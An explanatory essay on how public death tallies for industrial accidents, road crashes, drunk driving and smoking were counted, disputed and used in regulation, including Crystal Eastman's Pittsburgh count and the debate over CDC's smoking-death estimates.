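# How public tallies of deaths from technology have shaped regulation and industry behavior

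## What a public death tally is and how it can lead to reform

A death tally is a running or periodic public total of the deaths that someone attributes to a product or technology. Governments, companies, newspapers and campaigners have kept tallies for motor vehicles, cigarettes, firearms and, most recently, AI chatbots. Some are a single figure that an agency publishes once a year, while others list each person who died. People compile them for insurance, research and record-keeping, but also to win an argument about whether a product or technology is too dangerous in its present form, and this last use connects tallies with regulation.

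### Who counts, and what they count

Government bodies keep official counts under published rules. Makers or sellers produce industry counts, either by collecting the figures themselves or by interpreting someone else's. Campaigners or volunteers who want the product changed or restricted keep activist counts, and reporters keep press counts. All four kinds of count covered American industrial accidents in the 1900s. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, had years of figures on deaths among train crews. U.S. Steel kept central accident records for its plants, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*. In 1907 the journalist William Hard estimated that about 1,200 of the roughly 10,000 men at the company's South Works in Chicago were killed or injured each year. Crystal Eastman, a lawyer who wanted a new accident law, went to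 Pittsburgh and counted the workplace deaths there.

Tallies also differ in whether they count individual deaths or estimate a total statistically. A case register lists individually identified deaths, so a critic can look up the circumstances of any entry and argue that it does not belong. It also misses every death that nobody reported. Attributable deaths are a statistical estimate of the deaths that would not have occurred without an exposure. If 30 in every 1,000 exposed people die in a year, compared with 20 in every 1,000 otherwise similar people without the exposure, a statistician attributes 10 deaths per 1,000 to the exposure, though nobody can tell which 10 of the 30 they were. Such an estimate can include deaths that no coroner would link to the product, but critics will dispute whether the two groups were otherwise similar.

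### From a death to a demand

For a tally to lead to reform, someone has to record the deaths and someone has to add them up. The total has to reach people outside the trade, and they have to blame somebody for the deaths and demand a particular remedy. Then a legislature has to write a rule or a manufacturer has to change a design. The process can fail at any step. Eastman's count is a useful example because she described nearly every step.

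The first difficulty was getting a record of each death. Pennsylvania law required a report of each serious factory accident, but Eastman (1910) called the law "notoriously unenforced" in *Work-Accidents and the Law*, and the big companies closed their own records to the public. The coroner, however, had a file on every fatal accident in Allegheny County, the steel district around Pittsburgh. Eastman had come to the city for the Pittsburgh Survey, a study of living and working conditions sponsored by the Russell Sage Foundation. Her team got permission to use the files and copied out a card for each workplace death between July 1, 1906 and June 30, 1907, with the man's name, age, occupation and employer, the circumstances, the witnesses and the verdict. Then they looked for the families. They also asked the employers for their records, but saw them in only a third of the cases.

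The cards recorded 526 deaths: 195 steelworkers, 125 railroad men, 71 miners and 135 others, among them carpenters, linemen and teamsters. Compiling even a list like this involves choices about which deaths to include. This one included a messenger boy who died in a streetcar collision, because he was doing his regular work at the time. Eastman declined to produce a matching yearly total for injuries. She had 509 hospital cases from three months but no record of men who never reached a hospital, and she wrote that "a scratched finger and a lost leg can not be added together". Deaths are easier to add, which is probably one reason campaigners so often count them.

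The magazine *Charities and the Commons* published a summary of the results in March 1909, and the book followed in May 1910. Its frontispiece was a "death calendar" with a red X for each worker on the day he died. The Los Angeles Times' *Shutting Down the 'Death Calendar'* describes days without a mark as rare. The total was news partly because there had never been one. Eastman wrote that Pittsburgh "had not even counted its killed and injured".

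The count of 526 deaths did not show who was at fault. Employers' superintendents and claim agents told Eastman that 95 percent of accidents were caused by the carelessness of the man who got hurt, and she found that most influential people in the city believed them. She could test this claim because she had case files. The evidence allowed some judgment on 377 fatal accidents. It indicated that only the employer or his managers were responsible in 30 percent of them, only the victims or their fellow workmen in 28 percent, both sides in 16 percent and neither in 26 percent. Victims bore some responsibility for 32 percent of the deaths. After setting aside men who were new to the job, very young, physically weak or drunk, she attributed 21 percent to the victim's carelessness.

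These are soft numbers, and Eastman admitted it. Witnesses at an inquest usually worked for the company, and a foreman's easiest course was to blame the dead man. But that bias runs in the employers' favor, so their 95 percent looks badly wrong even on evidence tilted toward it. (Her own sorting of the cases could have tilted the other way, though it would have had to tilt a very long way.)

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield, in his 1981 study of drinking and driving, *The culture of public problems*, treated public problems as things that some group comes to "own". Owning a problem, as The Communication Initiative explains, means having the power to define and publicize it. Pittsburgh's employers had owned work accidents in this sense. They held the records, and business and professional men repeated their account of the causes. Eastman's count gave other people facts that did not depend on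 the companies' goodwill.

Gusfield also distinguished causal responsibility (what causes a harm) from political responsibility (who has to deal with it). Eastman's argument depends on this distinction. She concluded that accidents were seldom anyone's direct personal fault and happened more or less inevitably in industry as Americans then ran it, but she still wanted employers to pay.

Eastman had a remedy in mind before she counted the deaths. In *Work Accidents and Employers' Liability* (1910), a speech reprinted on the site Speaking While Female, she told a charities conference that investigators should have a rough plan for curing an evil before they start studying it. She wanted the Pittsburgh facts "to substantiate our conviction and give weight to our demand for legislation". This invites suspicion of bias, but she counted every work death in the coroner's files for a fixed year,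 which left her little room to pick convenient cases.

Eastman wanted workmen's compensation, under which an employer pays a set amount for an accident at work regardless of fault. Germany had adopted it in 1884 and England in 1897. In most American states, an injured man had to sue and prove negligence. He could lose if he had known of the danger and kept working, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if he had been even slightly careless himself. The visits to the families showed how little employers paid. Half the families of the married men had received nothing, or only funeral expenses. In 139 cases where Eastman knew both the payment and the man's earnings, the widows and children received $74,305 in total, while the men had together been earning $109,262 a year. Of 132 widows, 53 went out to work within a year. These figures supported compensation better than the count of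 526 deaths could, because the count alone would have been just as good a reason to require guards on machines.

### The law, the court and the fire

New York set up a commission on employers' liability in June 1909, and Governor Hughes appointed Eastman to it along with thirteen men. The commission reported on March 19, 1910, and proposed two bills. One would let employers and workers agree to compensation. The other would make compensation compulsory in eight kinds of dangerous work, including railroading, tunneling, scaffold work and the steel framing of buildings. The employer would pay four years' wages, up to $3,000, for a death, and a disabled worker would receive half pay, up to $10 a week, for at most eight years.

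The count showed where men were dying, but it had little to do with which workers the law covered. The list left out manufacturing as far as possible. Eastman explained in the speech that factory owners could fairly complain about competitors in states without such a law, and that nearly all the lawyers the commission consulted thought a general act unconstitutional. Most steelworkers, the largest group among the 526 deaths she counted, would therefore have got nothing from a law like New York's.

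New York's legislature passed the compulsory workers' compensation act on May 24, 1910, and it took effect on September 1, according to the law journal article *New York State's 2007 workers' compensation reform*. The next day, a railroad switchman named Earl Ives injured himself at work. His case reached the state's highest court, which struck down the act on March 24, 1911 as a taking of employers' property without due process of law. The state then amended its constitution. The governor approved a new compulsory law on December 16, 1913, which made employers liable from July 1, 1914, according to Jones's *Digest of the New York Workmen's Compensation Law* (1914). The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the modern system in 1917, according to the law firm Brandon J. Broderick.

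On March 25, 1911, the day after the court's ruling, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in New York City killed 146 people, most of them young women.

The political scientist John Kingdon's account of how issues reach lawmakers helps explain why the fire mattered so much. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes it as three streams: people come to see a situation as a problem, experts work out proposals, and elections or shifts in public mood make action possible. People can notice a problem through an indicator, which is a measurement, such as a death rate, that usually shows slow change, or through a focusing event, which is sudden, rare and harmful. A death tally is an indicator, and indicators are easy to ignore. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* notes that many statistical changes lead to nothing, and that interest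 groups and officials use the numbers to push policies they already prefer. Eastman's own account of her work fits that description.

Allegheny County lost about ten workers a week in the year she studied, so the fire killed about as many people in an afternoon as Pittsburgh's industries did in fourteen weeks. Nobody had marched over those industrial deaths, but *Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire* (2023), from the Historical Society of the New York Courts, recounts that huge crowds came when the garment workers' union called a day of mourning after the fire. The state created a Factory Investigating Commission, which gave reformers a chance to use what they had known for years about hazards, most of which had little to do with the fire. Frances Perkins, who worked with the reformers and later became Secretary of Labor, recalled in reminiscences on Columbia University's site that they already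 knew of other great hazards in factories and thought "we might as well do the whole show while we were started". The commission went on to investigate working conditions across a wide range of industries.

According to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, the effect of focusing events varies with the time and the policy field. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* lists workmen's compensation among the reforms that followed the Triangle fire. That sequence is correct, but the legislature had already passed one compensation law ten months before the fire, so the fire can't explain that original law. The obstacle in 1911 was the state constitution, and the fire may have added urgency to the amendment.

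### Did the count cause the reform?

According to a historical marker in Pittsburgh, Eastman's study "led to industrial accident prevention programs and workers' compensation laws" (text reproduced in ExplorePAHistory's *Work Accidents and the Law*). Checking this claim in a few ways gives mixed results.

Isaac Rubinow, a leading advocate of social insurance, called Eastman's book "the single strongest force" in arousing the public on industrial accidents, a judgment that the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* repeats. The book came out in the month when New York passed its law, two months after the commission had reported, but the short version of March 1909 was early enough to have helped bring the commission about. The book was also early enough to have influenced the wave of state laws that began in 1911. It is harder to credit Eastman's count with the accident prevention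 programs. U.S. Steel's safety officials had met every year since 1906, and the company set up a central safety committee in 1908, before Eastman had published anything. The company's private count seems to have mattered more to these programs. The U.S. Department of Labor lists U.S. Steel's centralized accident records among several reasons for them, along with bad publicity and pressure from unions.

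Another check is whether lawmakers used the figures in hearings, reports or the text of a statute. New York's commission included Eastman, but it also gathered its own cases, including 236 deaths. In more than half of these, the dependent families received nothing beyond funeral expenses. The commission's report based its argument on the poverty that accidents caused. New York seems to have drawn far more on Eastman and her method than on her Pittsburgh count of 526 deaths.

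Comparable death tolls did not always lead to compensation laws. By 1910 the Interstate Commerce Commission's figures on deaths and injuries among trainmen went back fifteen years, yet no state had a lasting compensation law. Pennsylvania, where the 526 deaths in one county occurred, passed its first general compensation law in 1915, after more than twenty other states, according to the dates in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000). If the count had been enough to bring about a law, Pennsylvania should have acted earlier. States differ in many ways besides their death tolls, so the delay shows only that the count wasn't sufficient, not that it had no effect.

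The most serious problem with the marker's version is that workers' compensation may have had other causes. Fishback and Kantor, two economic historians, argue that employers, unions and insurers each came to expect to gain from compensation because the old system of lawsuits was becoming unpredictable. Between 1900 and 1911, the number of states with laws limiting employers' defenses in non-railroad accident suits rose from 7 to 23. Non-railroad accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 a year to 490, and insurance premiums also increased. The American Federation of Labor, which had preferred to push for laws making it easier for workers to sue, began supporting compensation in 1909, and the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed it in 1911. Fishback and Kantor attribute New York's commission to years of pressure from organized labor, whose liability bills had failed in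 1907, 1908 and 1909.

Fishback and Kantor compared when states adopted workers' compensation laws and found that strong unions, manufacturing lobbies and large, productive firms sped up adoption. Social reformers had more influence on what went into a law, such as the level of benefits, than on whether a state passed one. Fishback and Kantor credit the reformers' statistics and publicity with drawing substantially more attention to accidents, but note that some of the apparent rise in accidents may have come from better reporting. On this evidence, compensation laws would probably have passed without Eastman's count of 526 deaths, though perhaps later in some states and with lower benefits for widows.

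## How inclusion rules and denominators change the total

Every tally of deaths needs an inclusion rule, which determines which deaths count. Crystal Eastman, for example, had to decide whether to include a messenger boy who died in a streetcar collision among Pittsburgh's workplace deaths. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, the number the total is divided by, such as population or miles driven. American road deaths show how much these choices matter, because the federal government publishes its rules and other organizations count many of the same deaths differently.

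### Which road deaths count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census of fatal crashes with data going back to 1975. According to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a crash enters FARS if it involves a motor vehicle traveling on a road customarily open to the public and someone dies within 30 days of the crash. The Alaska Department of Transportation's *FARS Criteria* gives the limit as 720 hours and adds that the death must result directly from the crash and not from deliberate intent.

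NHTSA therefore leaves out a driver who dies in the hospital five weeks after a collision, and a child who dies under a car in a private driveway. Yet it counts even a van left unattended in a traffic lane at rush hour as "in transport". The rules also sometimes change. Since 2022 NHTSA has no longer treated motorized bicycles as motor vehicles, so crashes involving only those bicycles have dropped out of the count.

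The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, works from death certificates. It counts deaths up to a year after the crash, including those in driveways, in parking lots and on private roads. According to the council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates*, FARS omits 800 to 1,000 deaths a year because of its 30-day limit and 900 to 1,900 because they happened off public roads.

For the first half of 2026, the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* gives 18,460 deaths, while NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750. The deaths that NHTSA's rules leave out would come to roughly 850 to 1,450 in half a year, which explains at least half of the 1,710 gap but probably not all of it. Both figures are early estimates, so some of the gap may come from the estimation. Both organizations report a fall of 2 to 2.5 percent from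 the year before. An inclusion rule that stays the same from year to year can change the total a lot without changing the direction of the trend.

### Filling in the missing blood tests

Deaths that involve alcohol are harder to count because many drivers in fatal crashes have no test result on file. States and localities have their own guidelines on when to test. Blood alcohol concentration (BAC) is measured in grams of alcohol per deciliter of blood, and the legal limit for most adult drivers is .08 in every state except Utah, where it is .05.

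NHTSA fills in missing BAC results with a method called multiple imputation. A statistical model predicts each one from the time of day, the type of crash, the vehicle's role in it, and the driver's age, sex, seat belt use and previous violations. The most important input is the police officer's judgment of whether alcohol was involved. The model produces ten plausible values for each missing result, and analysts average across them. If three of the ten values for an untested driver are .08 or higher, that driver adds 0.3 to the national count of drunk drivers.

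FARS is a case register, but the alcohol count drawn from it is partly a statistical estimate because the register doesn't show which untested drivers were drunk. The documentation for rfars, a software package for working with FARS data, notes that counts based only on recorded test results and police reports are smaller than those based on imputation.

Some street safety advocates have objected to this. Streetsblog USA's *Federal Drunk Walking Stats Are Flimsy and Dangerous* (2020) reported a 20.3 percent gap between the number of drinking pedestrians recorded in the database and the figure NHTSA used in a campaign against drunk walking. Martyn Williams, an advocate in Halifax, called the campaign "far more than just misleading and offensive". The complaint has some merit, since the officer's opinion counts for so much and a dead pedestrian can't dispute it. But counting only the recorded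 results would amount to assuming that every untested person was sober, which is surely less accurate.

### Two totals for drunk driving

NHTSA (2007) published two totals for traffic deaths involving alcohol in 2006, with enough detail to derive one from the other. It counted a death as "alcohol-related" if at least one driver, pedestrian or cyclist in the crash had a BAC of .01 or higher, which can mean a single drink. It counted a death as "alcohol-impaired" only if a driver or motorcycle rider had a BAC of .08 or higher.

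| Deaths in 2006 | Number |
|---|---|
| A driver or motorcycle rider at .08 or higher ("alcohol-impaired") | 13,470 |
| Only a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-occupant at .08 or higher | 1,651 |
| Highest BAC in the crash between .01 and .07 | 2,480 |
| All "alcohol-related" deaths (differs by one because of rounding) | 17,602 |

The larger total was 41 percent of all road deaths that year, and the smaller was 32 percent. NHTSA warns in its fact sheets that neither total measures how many deaths alcohol caused. For example, if a sober driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian who has had one beer, the death counts as alcohol-related. A death counts as alcohol-impaired even when the only drunk driver was waiting at a light and was hit by a sober one.

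For years NHTSA led with the larger figure. The quotation on the first page of its *Traffic Safety Facts 2001* gave 17,448 alcohol-related deaths. By March 2008 the agency had switched to the smaller figure, and its *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2008) led with 13,470. The 2007 research note had explained that the agency's impaired-driving programs focused on legally intoxicated drivers. The switch made the headline number for 2006 nearly a quarter smaller, although the number of people killed was the same.

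### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. NHTSA's published trends in deaths by driver blood alcohol concentration (BAC) start in 1982, after the campaign was under way. In 1984 Congress passed a law that withheld part of a state's federal highway money if it let people under 21 buy alcohol. In 2000 Congress used the same threat to push states to adopt a .08 BAC limit. The National Safety Council's *Road to Zero Safety Priority Statement* credits groups such as MADD with having "brought national attention to the staggering death toll on the roadways".

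That credits the number with drawing attention, but it is difficult to credit it with the laws too. MADD also had bereaved mothers, and neither law followed from the number. Even in 2006, people aged 16 to 20 made up only 1,648 of the 13,470 alcohol-impaired deaths. Half of the drinking drivers in that year's fatal crashes were at .16 or above, twice the new limit and far over the old one of .10. A total that included deaths in those drivers' crashes helped make the case for a rule aimed at drivers between .08 and .10.

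DUI Central, a blog hostile to drunk-driving laws, accuses MADD of using "altered statistics" to win the .08 limit. Its post *MADD Statistics Again Debunked* cites a Los Angeles Times study, which found that only about 5,000 of the nearly 18,000 deaths in the federal figure for 2002 involved a drunk driver killing a sober person.

The figure of 5,000 is plausible. Of the 13,470 people who died in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2006, 8,615 were drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of .08 or higher. Another 2,429 were passengers of such drivers, 1,597 were in other vehicles, and 807 were on foot, on bicycles or otherwise outside a vehicle. Excluding the drunk drivers leaves 4,855 people, though some of them had probably been drinking too.

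But most of the difference comes from whom each total counts, so "inflated" is the wrong word for it. The critics count only victims whom someone else killed, while the larger totals also include people who died from their own drunk driving, and the law has reason to care about both. Light drinking doesn't account for most of the alcohol-related figure either, since 86 percent of the 17,602 deaths involved somebody at .08 or higher. The critics have a stronger case when they object to the word "killed". NHTSA cautions that its count does not show that alcohol caused a death, yet MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024* opens with the statement that drunk driving "killed 11,904 people". MADD now uses the smaller count, although the same release still calls the crashes "alcohol-related".

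Sources also disagree about whether the laws worked. DUI Central asserts that the .08 limit had no measurable effect on death rates. NHTSA cites a 2008 study of the fall in alcohol-impaired driving between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. The study attributed much of the fall to legislation, including drinking-age laws and .08 limits, and to demographic trends such as an aging population and more women drivers. Most of that fall came before Congress pressed every state to adopt .08, so the fall is better evidence that drinking-age laws worked than that the national limit did.

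Blaming drivers probably made this count easier for car makers to accept, though this is an inference from who had to change. The drinking-age law and the .08 limit put demands on states, bars and drivers, but required nothing of manufacturers. In his study of drinking and driving, Gusfield questioned why people blamed crashes on the motorist rather than on the car or the lack of other transport. The same deaths could support other tallies. Of the alcohol-impaired passenger-vehicle drivers who died in 2024 and whose belt use was known, 64 percent were not wearing seat belts, so a campaigner for better restraints could count those deaths too.

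The count can also work against manufacturers. In *More than 13,000 People Died in Alcohol-Related Crashes for Second Straight Year* (2024), MADD used the total to demand that all new vehicles include technology to prevent impaired driving, and urged NHTSA to meet a November deadline for the regulation. That would make drunk driving partly a problem of vehicle design, and manufacturers would bear the cost first.

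### Dividing by people or by miles

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 50,894 deaths on American roads in 1966, the year Congress passed the vehicle safety law. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 36,640 deaths for 2025, the latest full year. The country had about 196.6 million people in 1966. By July 2025 it had about 341.8 million, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026).

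| | 1966 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50,894 | 36,640 | −28% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 25.9 | 10.7 | −59% |
| Deaths per 100 million miles driven | 5.50 | 1.10 | −80% |

(The 1966 total may be a few percent too high for this comparison, because FHWA applies the 30-day limit only from 1976.)

All three rows are correct. They differ because the United States has more people than in 1966 and more driving per person. The risk per person equals the risk per mile multiplied by the miles per person. The risk per mile fell to a fifth of its 1966 level, but vehicle travel rose from about 4,700 miles per person in 1966 to about 9,700 in 2025, so the risk per person fell by less.

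The choice between a count and a rate can decide whether there is any progress to report. In 2011, 32,479 people died on American roads, a rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. The rate for 2025 is the same, but with 4,161 more deaths. Alcohol-impaired driving killed 13,582 people in 2005, the most since 1993, when it killed 13,739. Those totals suggest little progress in twelve years, but Americans drove 30 percent more in 2005 than in 1993, and alcohol-impaired deaths per mile had fallen by about 24 percent, compared with 17 percent for all road deaths.

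Officials announcing progress tend to favor the mileage rate. NHTSA's release on the first half of 2026 put "second-lowest half-year fatality rate in U.S. history" directly under the headline. In April, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) claimed record lows for both deaths and the rate. Both claims are false. FHWA's table shows fewer deaths in every year from 2009 to 2015 and in 2019, and the 2025 rate was the second lowest.

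Campaigners usually prefer the total because people can picture a number of victims more easily than a rate. MADD's chief executive compared the 11,904 deaths of 2024 to the crowd in a college basketball arena and asked people to "imagine them all gone". Expressed as a rate, the same toll is 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles.

The per-person rate suits people who treat road deaths as a public health problem, because it lets them compare crashes with diseases and one country with another. The United States also looks worse on this measure. The International Transport Forum's *United States Road Safety* observed that the country may look less effective than many European ones per capita, but cautioned about comparing the whole United States with individual countries.

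Deaths per mile driven are useful for judging how safe a car or road is for a given amount of use. They are a poor guide to how much harm driving does to a population, because extra driving adds to the denominator and can lower the rate while more people die. By 1937 the rate per mile had fallen 65 percent from its 1913 level, yet the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* lists 1937 as the worst year on record for deaths per person, at 30.8 per 100,000. Using the number of AI users as a denominator raises the same problem.

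## Estimating smoking deaths and using the estimate

Nobody can count smoking deaths one by one, the way NHTSA counts deaths in car crashes. The lung cancer, heart attacks and strokes that kill smokers also kill people who never smoked, and most people who die from smoking in a given year started 30 to 50 years earlier. The American total, now about 490,000 a year, is therefore an estimate of deaths attributable to smoking.

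### The attributable fraction

The calculation uses the attributable fraction (AF), the share of deaths from a disease that would not have occurred without the exposure. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), Levin proposed the measure in 1953 and attributed 62 to 92 percent of the lung cancer cases in several study populations to smoking. The formula is:

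AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people who smoke, and RR is the relative risk, meaning the death rate from the disease among smokers divided by the rate among people who have never smoked. If the never-smokers' rate is 1, the rate for the whole population is 1 + p(RR − 1). Without smoking it would be 1, so the excess is p(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by the population's rate gives the fraction of deaths attributable to smoking.

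Suppose a quarter of adults smoke, so p = 0.25. If smokers die of a disease at 20 times the rate of never-smokers, as is roughly true for lung cancer, the fraction is 4.75/5.75, or 83 percent. If they die at twice the rate, the fraction is 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. The table applies these fractions to a million adults, using invented death rates for a rare disease and a common one.

| Deaths per million adults | Rare disease, RR = 20 | Common disease, RR = 2 |
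|---|---|---|
| If nobody smoked | 100 | 4,000 |
| Among the 750,000 nonsmokers | 75 | 3,000 |
| Among the 250,000 smokers | 500 | 2,000 |
| Total | 575 | 5,000 |
| Attributable to smoking | 475 (83%) | 1,000 (20%) |

The common disease adds more than twice as many deaths to the smoking total as the rare one, even though smoking accounts for only a fifth of the deaths from it. Attributing those deaths to smoking is also much easier to dispute. If half of the smokers' extra risk came from something else, such as drinking or poverty, the share of deaths attributed to smoking would fall from 83 to 70 percent for the rare disease and from 20 to 11 percent for the common one. The common disease would lose nearly half of its attributed deaths.

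A doubled risk is also easier to explain by something other than smoking. Some other habit would have to be at least twice as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to account for a doubling, and at least 20 times as common to account for a twentyfold difference. Heavy drinking might come close to being twice as common.

### How CDC reaches 480,000

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, makes the national estimate. It starts with the diseases that evidence shows smoking can cause. For each disease, it takes relative risks from cohort studies, which follow large groups of smokers and nonsmokers for years and record who dies. It takes the proportion of smokers from a national household survey. CDC then calculates the attributable fraction separately for men and women in four age groups and multiplies each fraction by the number of deaths from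 the disease. In practice, it also needs a relative risk for former smokers, and *Methodologies used to estimate tobacco-attributable mortality* gives a version of the formula that treats them as a separate group.

For 2005 to 2009, the method gave these annual averages:

| Cause | Estimated deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Cancers | 163,700 |
| Cardiovascular and metabolic diseases | 160,600 |
| Lung diseases other than cancer | 113,100 |
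| Heart disease and lung cancer from secondhand smoke | 41,280 |
| Infant deaths from smoking in pregnancy | 1,015 |
| Fires started by smoking | 620 |
| Total | about 480,300 |

CDC had revised its method in 2013, adding diseases, age groups and relative risks from newer studies. The old method would have given 382,000 deaths for the first three rows instead of 437,400, so the revision raised that part of the total by about 15 percent with no change in the actual number of deaths. About 49,000 of the 55,400 additional estimated deaths were in the cardiovascular and metabolic group, where relative risks are modest and small changes in them affect the estimate most.

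Several known errors make the estimate too low. CDC uses the current proportion of smokers, although people dying now belong to generations that smoked more. Surveys miss some smokers, and the total leaves out deaths from cigars and pipes. A study described in the American Cancer Society's *Tobacco May Cause More Deaths than Currently Estimated* (2015) suggested that smoking may kill tens of thousands more people through diseases not on CDC's list. Other errors could make the estimate too high. Before 2013, CDC put everyone aged 65 and over in one group, which could overstate heart deaths because the relative risk falls steeply with age.

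The U.S. Surgeon General's *Eliminating Tobacco-Related Disease and Death* (2024) gives the latest official estimate of more than 473,000 deaths a year from smoking and more than 19,000 from secondhand smoke. The total has risen since 2014, even though the share of adults who smoke has fallen from 42 percent in the early 1960s to under 10 percent (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Because deaths lag smoking by decades, the total is a poor guide to whether a recent tobacco law is working.

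### The attack on the numbers

Cigarette companies disputed the statistics on smoking long before the government published a regular total of deaths. In January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) in a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) asserted that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that the statistics "could apply with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. In 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking one of the causes of lung cancer. According to the ABA Journal, the committee responded by denouncing epidemiology in general as a manipulation of statistics.

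This argument was weakest for lung cancer. Smokers are about 25 times as likely as nonsmokers to die of it, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and few other aspects of modern life differ nearly as much between the two groups.

In 1998, Robert Levy, a constitutional scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Rosalind Marimont, a retired government mathematician, made a more careful attack in "Lies, Damned Lies, & 400,000 Smoking-Related Deaths", published in Cato's magazine, *Regulation*. They accepted that cigarettes substantially increase the risk of lung cancer, bronchitis and emphysema, and focused their criticism on the other diseases. According to a point-by-point rebuttal, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Critical Assessment of "Lies, Damned Lies, & 400,000 Smoking-Related Deaths"* (1999), tobacco companies used the article in their defense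 in the Engle case, a Florida class action that they lost.

Levy and Marimont made their largest single cut to CDC's total of 418,690 deaths for 1990 by excluding every disease with a relative risk below 2, which removed 163,071 deaths. About half of the removed deaths were from ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart. They also removed 1,362 burn deaths, leaving 254,257.

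They justified the cutoff with a National Cancer Institute "guideline" and a federal reference manual for judges. The institute had no such guideline, according to the American Council on Science and Health. The quotation came from a 1994 press release about abortion and breast cancer. The courtroom threshold makes sense for a single plaintiff. At a relative risk of 2, half of the smokers' deaths are excess, so below that a smoker can't show that cigarettes were more likely than not to blame. But at a relative risk of 1.5, a third of the smokers' deaths are still excess, and it would be wrong to count none of them, even though each smoker might lose in court.

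### The comparison group

The CDC took its relative risks from a study of about a million volunteers whom the American Cancer Society enrolled in 1982. The volunteers were whiter, richer and better educated than the country as a whole, and died at lower rates. Levy and Marimont described a method that applies the death rate of the study's never-smokers to the whole population and attributes every death above that level to smoking. This would be a serious mistake, because it would count deaths caused by poverty as smoking deaths.

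CDC uses the ratio between the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers within the study. If both groups of volunteers die at half the national rate for their group, the ratio stays the same. The ratio would be wrong for the country only if smoking multiplied the risk of death by a different amount among poorer people. The U.S. Surgeon General's 2014 report considered this for newer cohorts and found that the relative risks for people with a high school education or less were similar to those for college graduates, or larger. Any resulting error would make the national estimate too low.

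Levy and Marimont relied on a 1993 study in which Sterling et al. replaced the volunteers with national survey data. This reduced an earlier estimate by the Surgeon General from 335,600 deaths to 203,200. But the same approach implausibly implied that having smoked in the past protected men over 65 against heart disease and stroke. Sterling was a longtime consultant to the tobacco industry, according to the American Council on Science and Health.

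### Confounding

Smokers on average drink more, exercise less and earn less than nonsmokers, and any of these differences could raise their death rate, a problem statisticians call confounding. When Sterling's group also adjusted for income and alcohol, their estimate fell again, to 150,000.

Michael Eriksen, who directed CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, replied for the agency in Regulation's *For the Record*. He wrote that adjusting for other risk factors changed the share of lung cancer deaths attributed to smoking by 1 to 2 percent and the share of heart disease deaths by less than 1 percent. Levy and Marimont objected that the analysis CDC had commissioned was not peer reviewed and had ignored diet, exercise, income and workplace exposures.

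That objection was reasonable in 1999 but soon became much weaker. Thun, Apicella and Henley (2000), in *Smoking vs Other Risk Factors as the Cause of Smoking-Attributable Deaths*, followed 974,150 people from the cancer society's study and adjusted for education, occupation, race, alcohol and diet. The adjustment lowered their national estimate from 401,109 deaths to 396,741, about 1 percent. They used the same volunteers, so the result can't settle doubts about who was in the study. *Smoking-attributable mortality in the United States*, which used a different method and also controlled for confounders, estimated 520,000 deaths a year for 2002 to 2006, more than CDC's own figure.

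Levy and Marimont also complained that the same arithmetic would attribute 504,000 deaths a year to lack of exercise and 649,000 to bad diet. Together with smoking, these would make up nearly 1.6 million of the 2.3 million deaths in 1995. They took this as proof that the method produces fictitious deaths, but attributable fractions can overlap. If a man's fatal heart attack required both his smoking and his poor diet, removing either would have saved him, so his death belongs in both totals. This overlap doesn't make the smoking estimate wrong, but adding that estimate to those for other risks would count some deaths more than once, which campaigners rarely mention.

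CDC also checked its method against death certificates in Oregon, which had asked doctors since 1989 to record whether tobacco had contributed to a death. Over eight years, the doctors' total and CDC's estimate differed by only 61 deaths. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Levy and Marimont pointed out, "contributed to" is a looser standard than "caused", and a doctor who knows that a patient smoked cannot tell whether the patient would have had the heart attack anyway.

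Representative Richard Burr of North Carolina, a tobacco-growing state, asked for an audit of CDC's estimates, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New CDC Study Finds 8.6 Million People in U.S. Suffer*. The GAO audit, *CDC's April 2002 Report On Smoking* (2003), concluded that the estimates "were reasonable".

### Age at death

Levy and Marimont had stronger evidence for their argument about age. CDC figures for 1990 to 1994 showed that nearly 60 percent of smoking deaths came at age 70 or later. The average age at death was about 72, compared with 39 for motor vehicle deaths. Apart from burn victims and infants, the total included nobody under 35. The American Council on Science and Health answered that more than half of smoking deaths occur between 35 and 69, but the share is 40 percent in the CDC table that Levy and Marimont printed.

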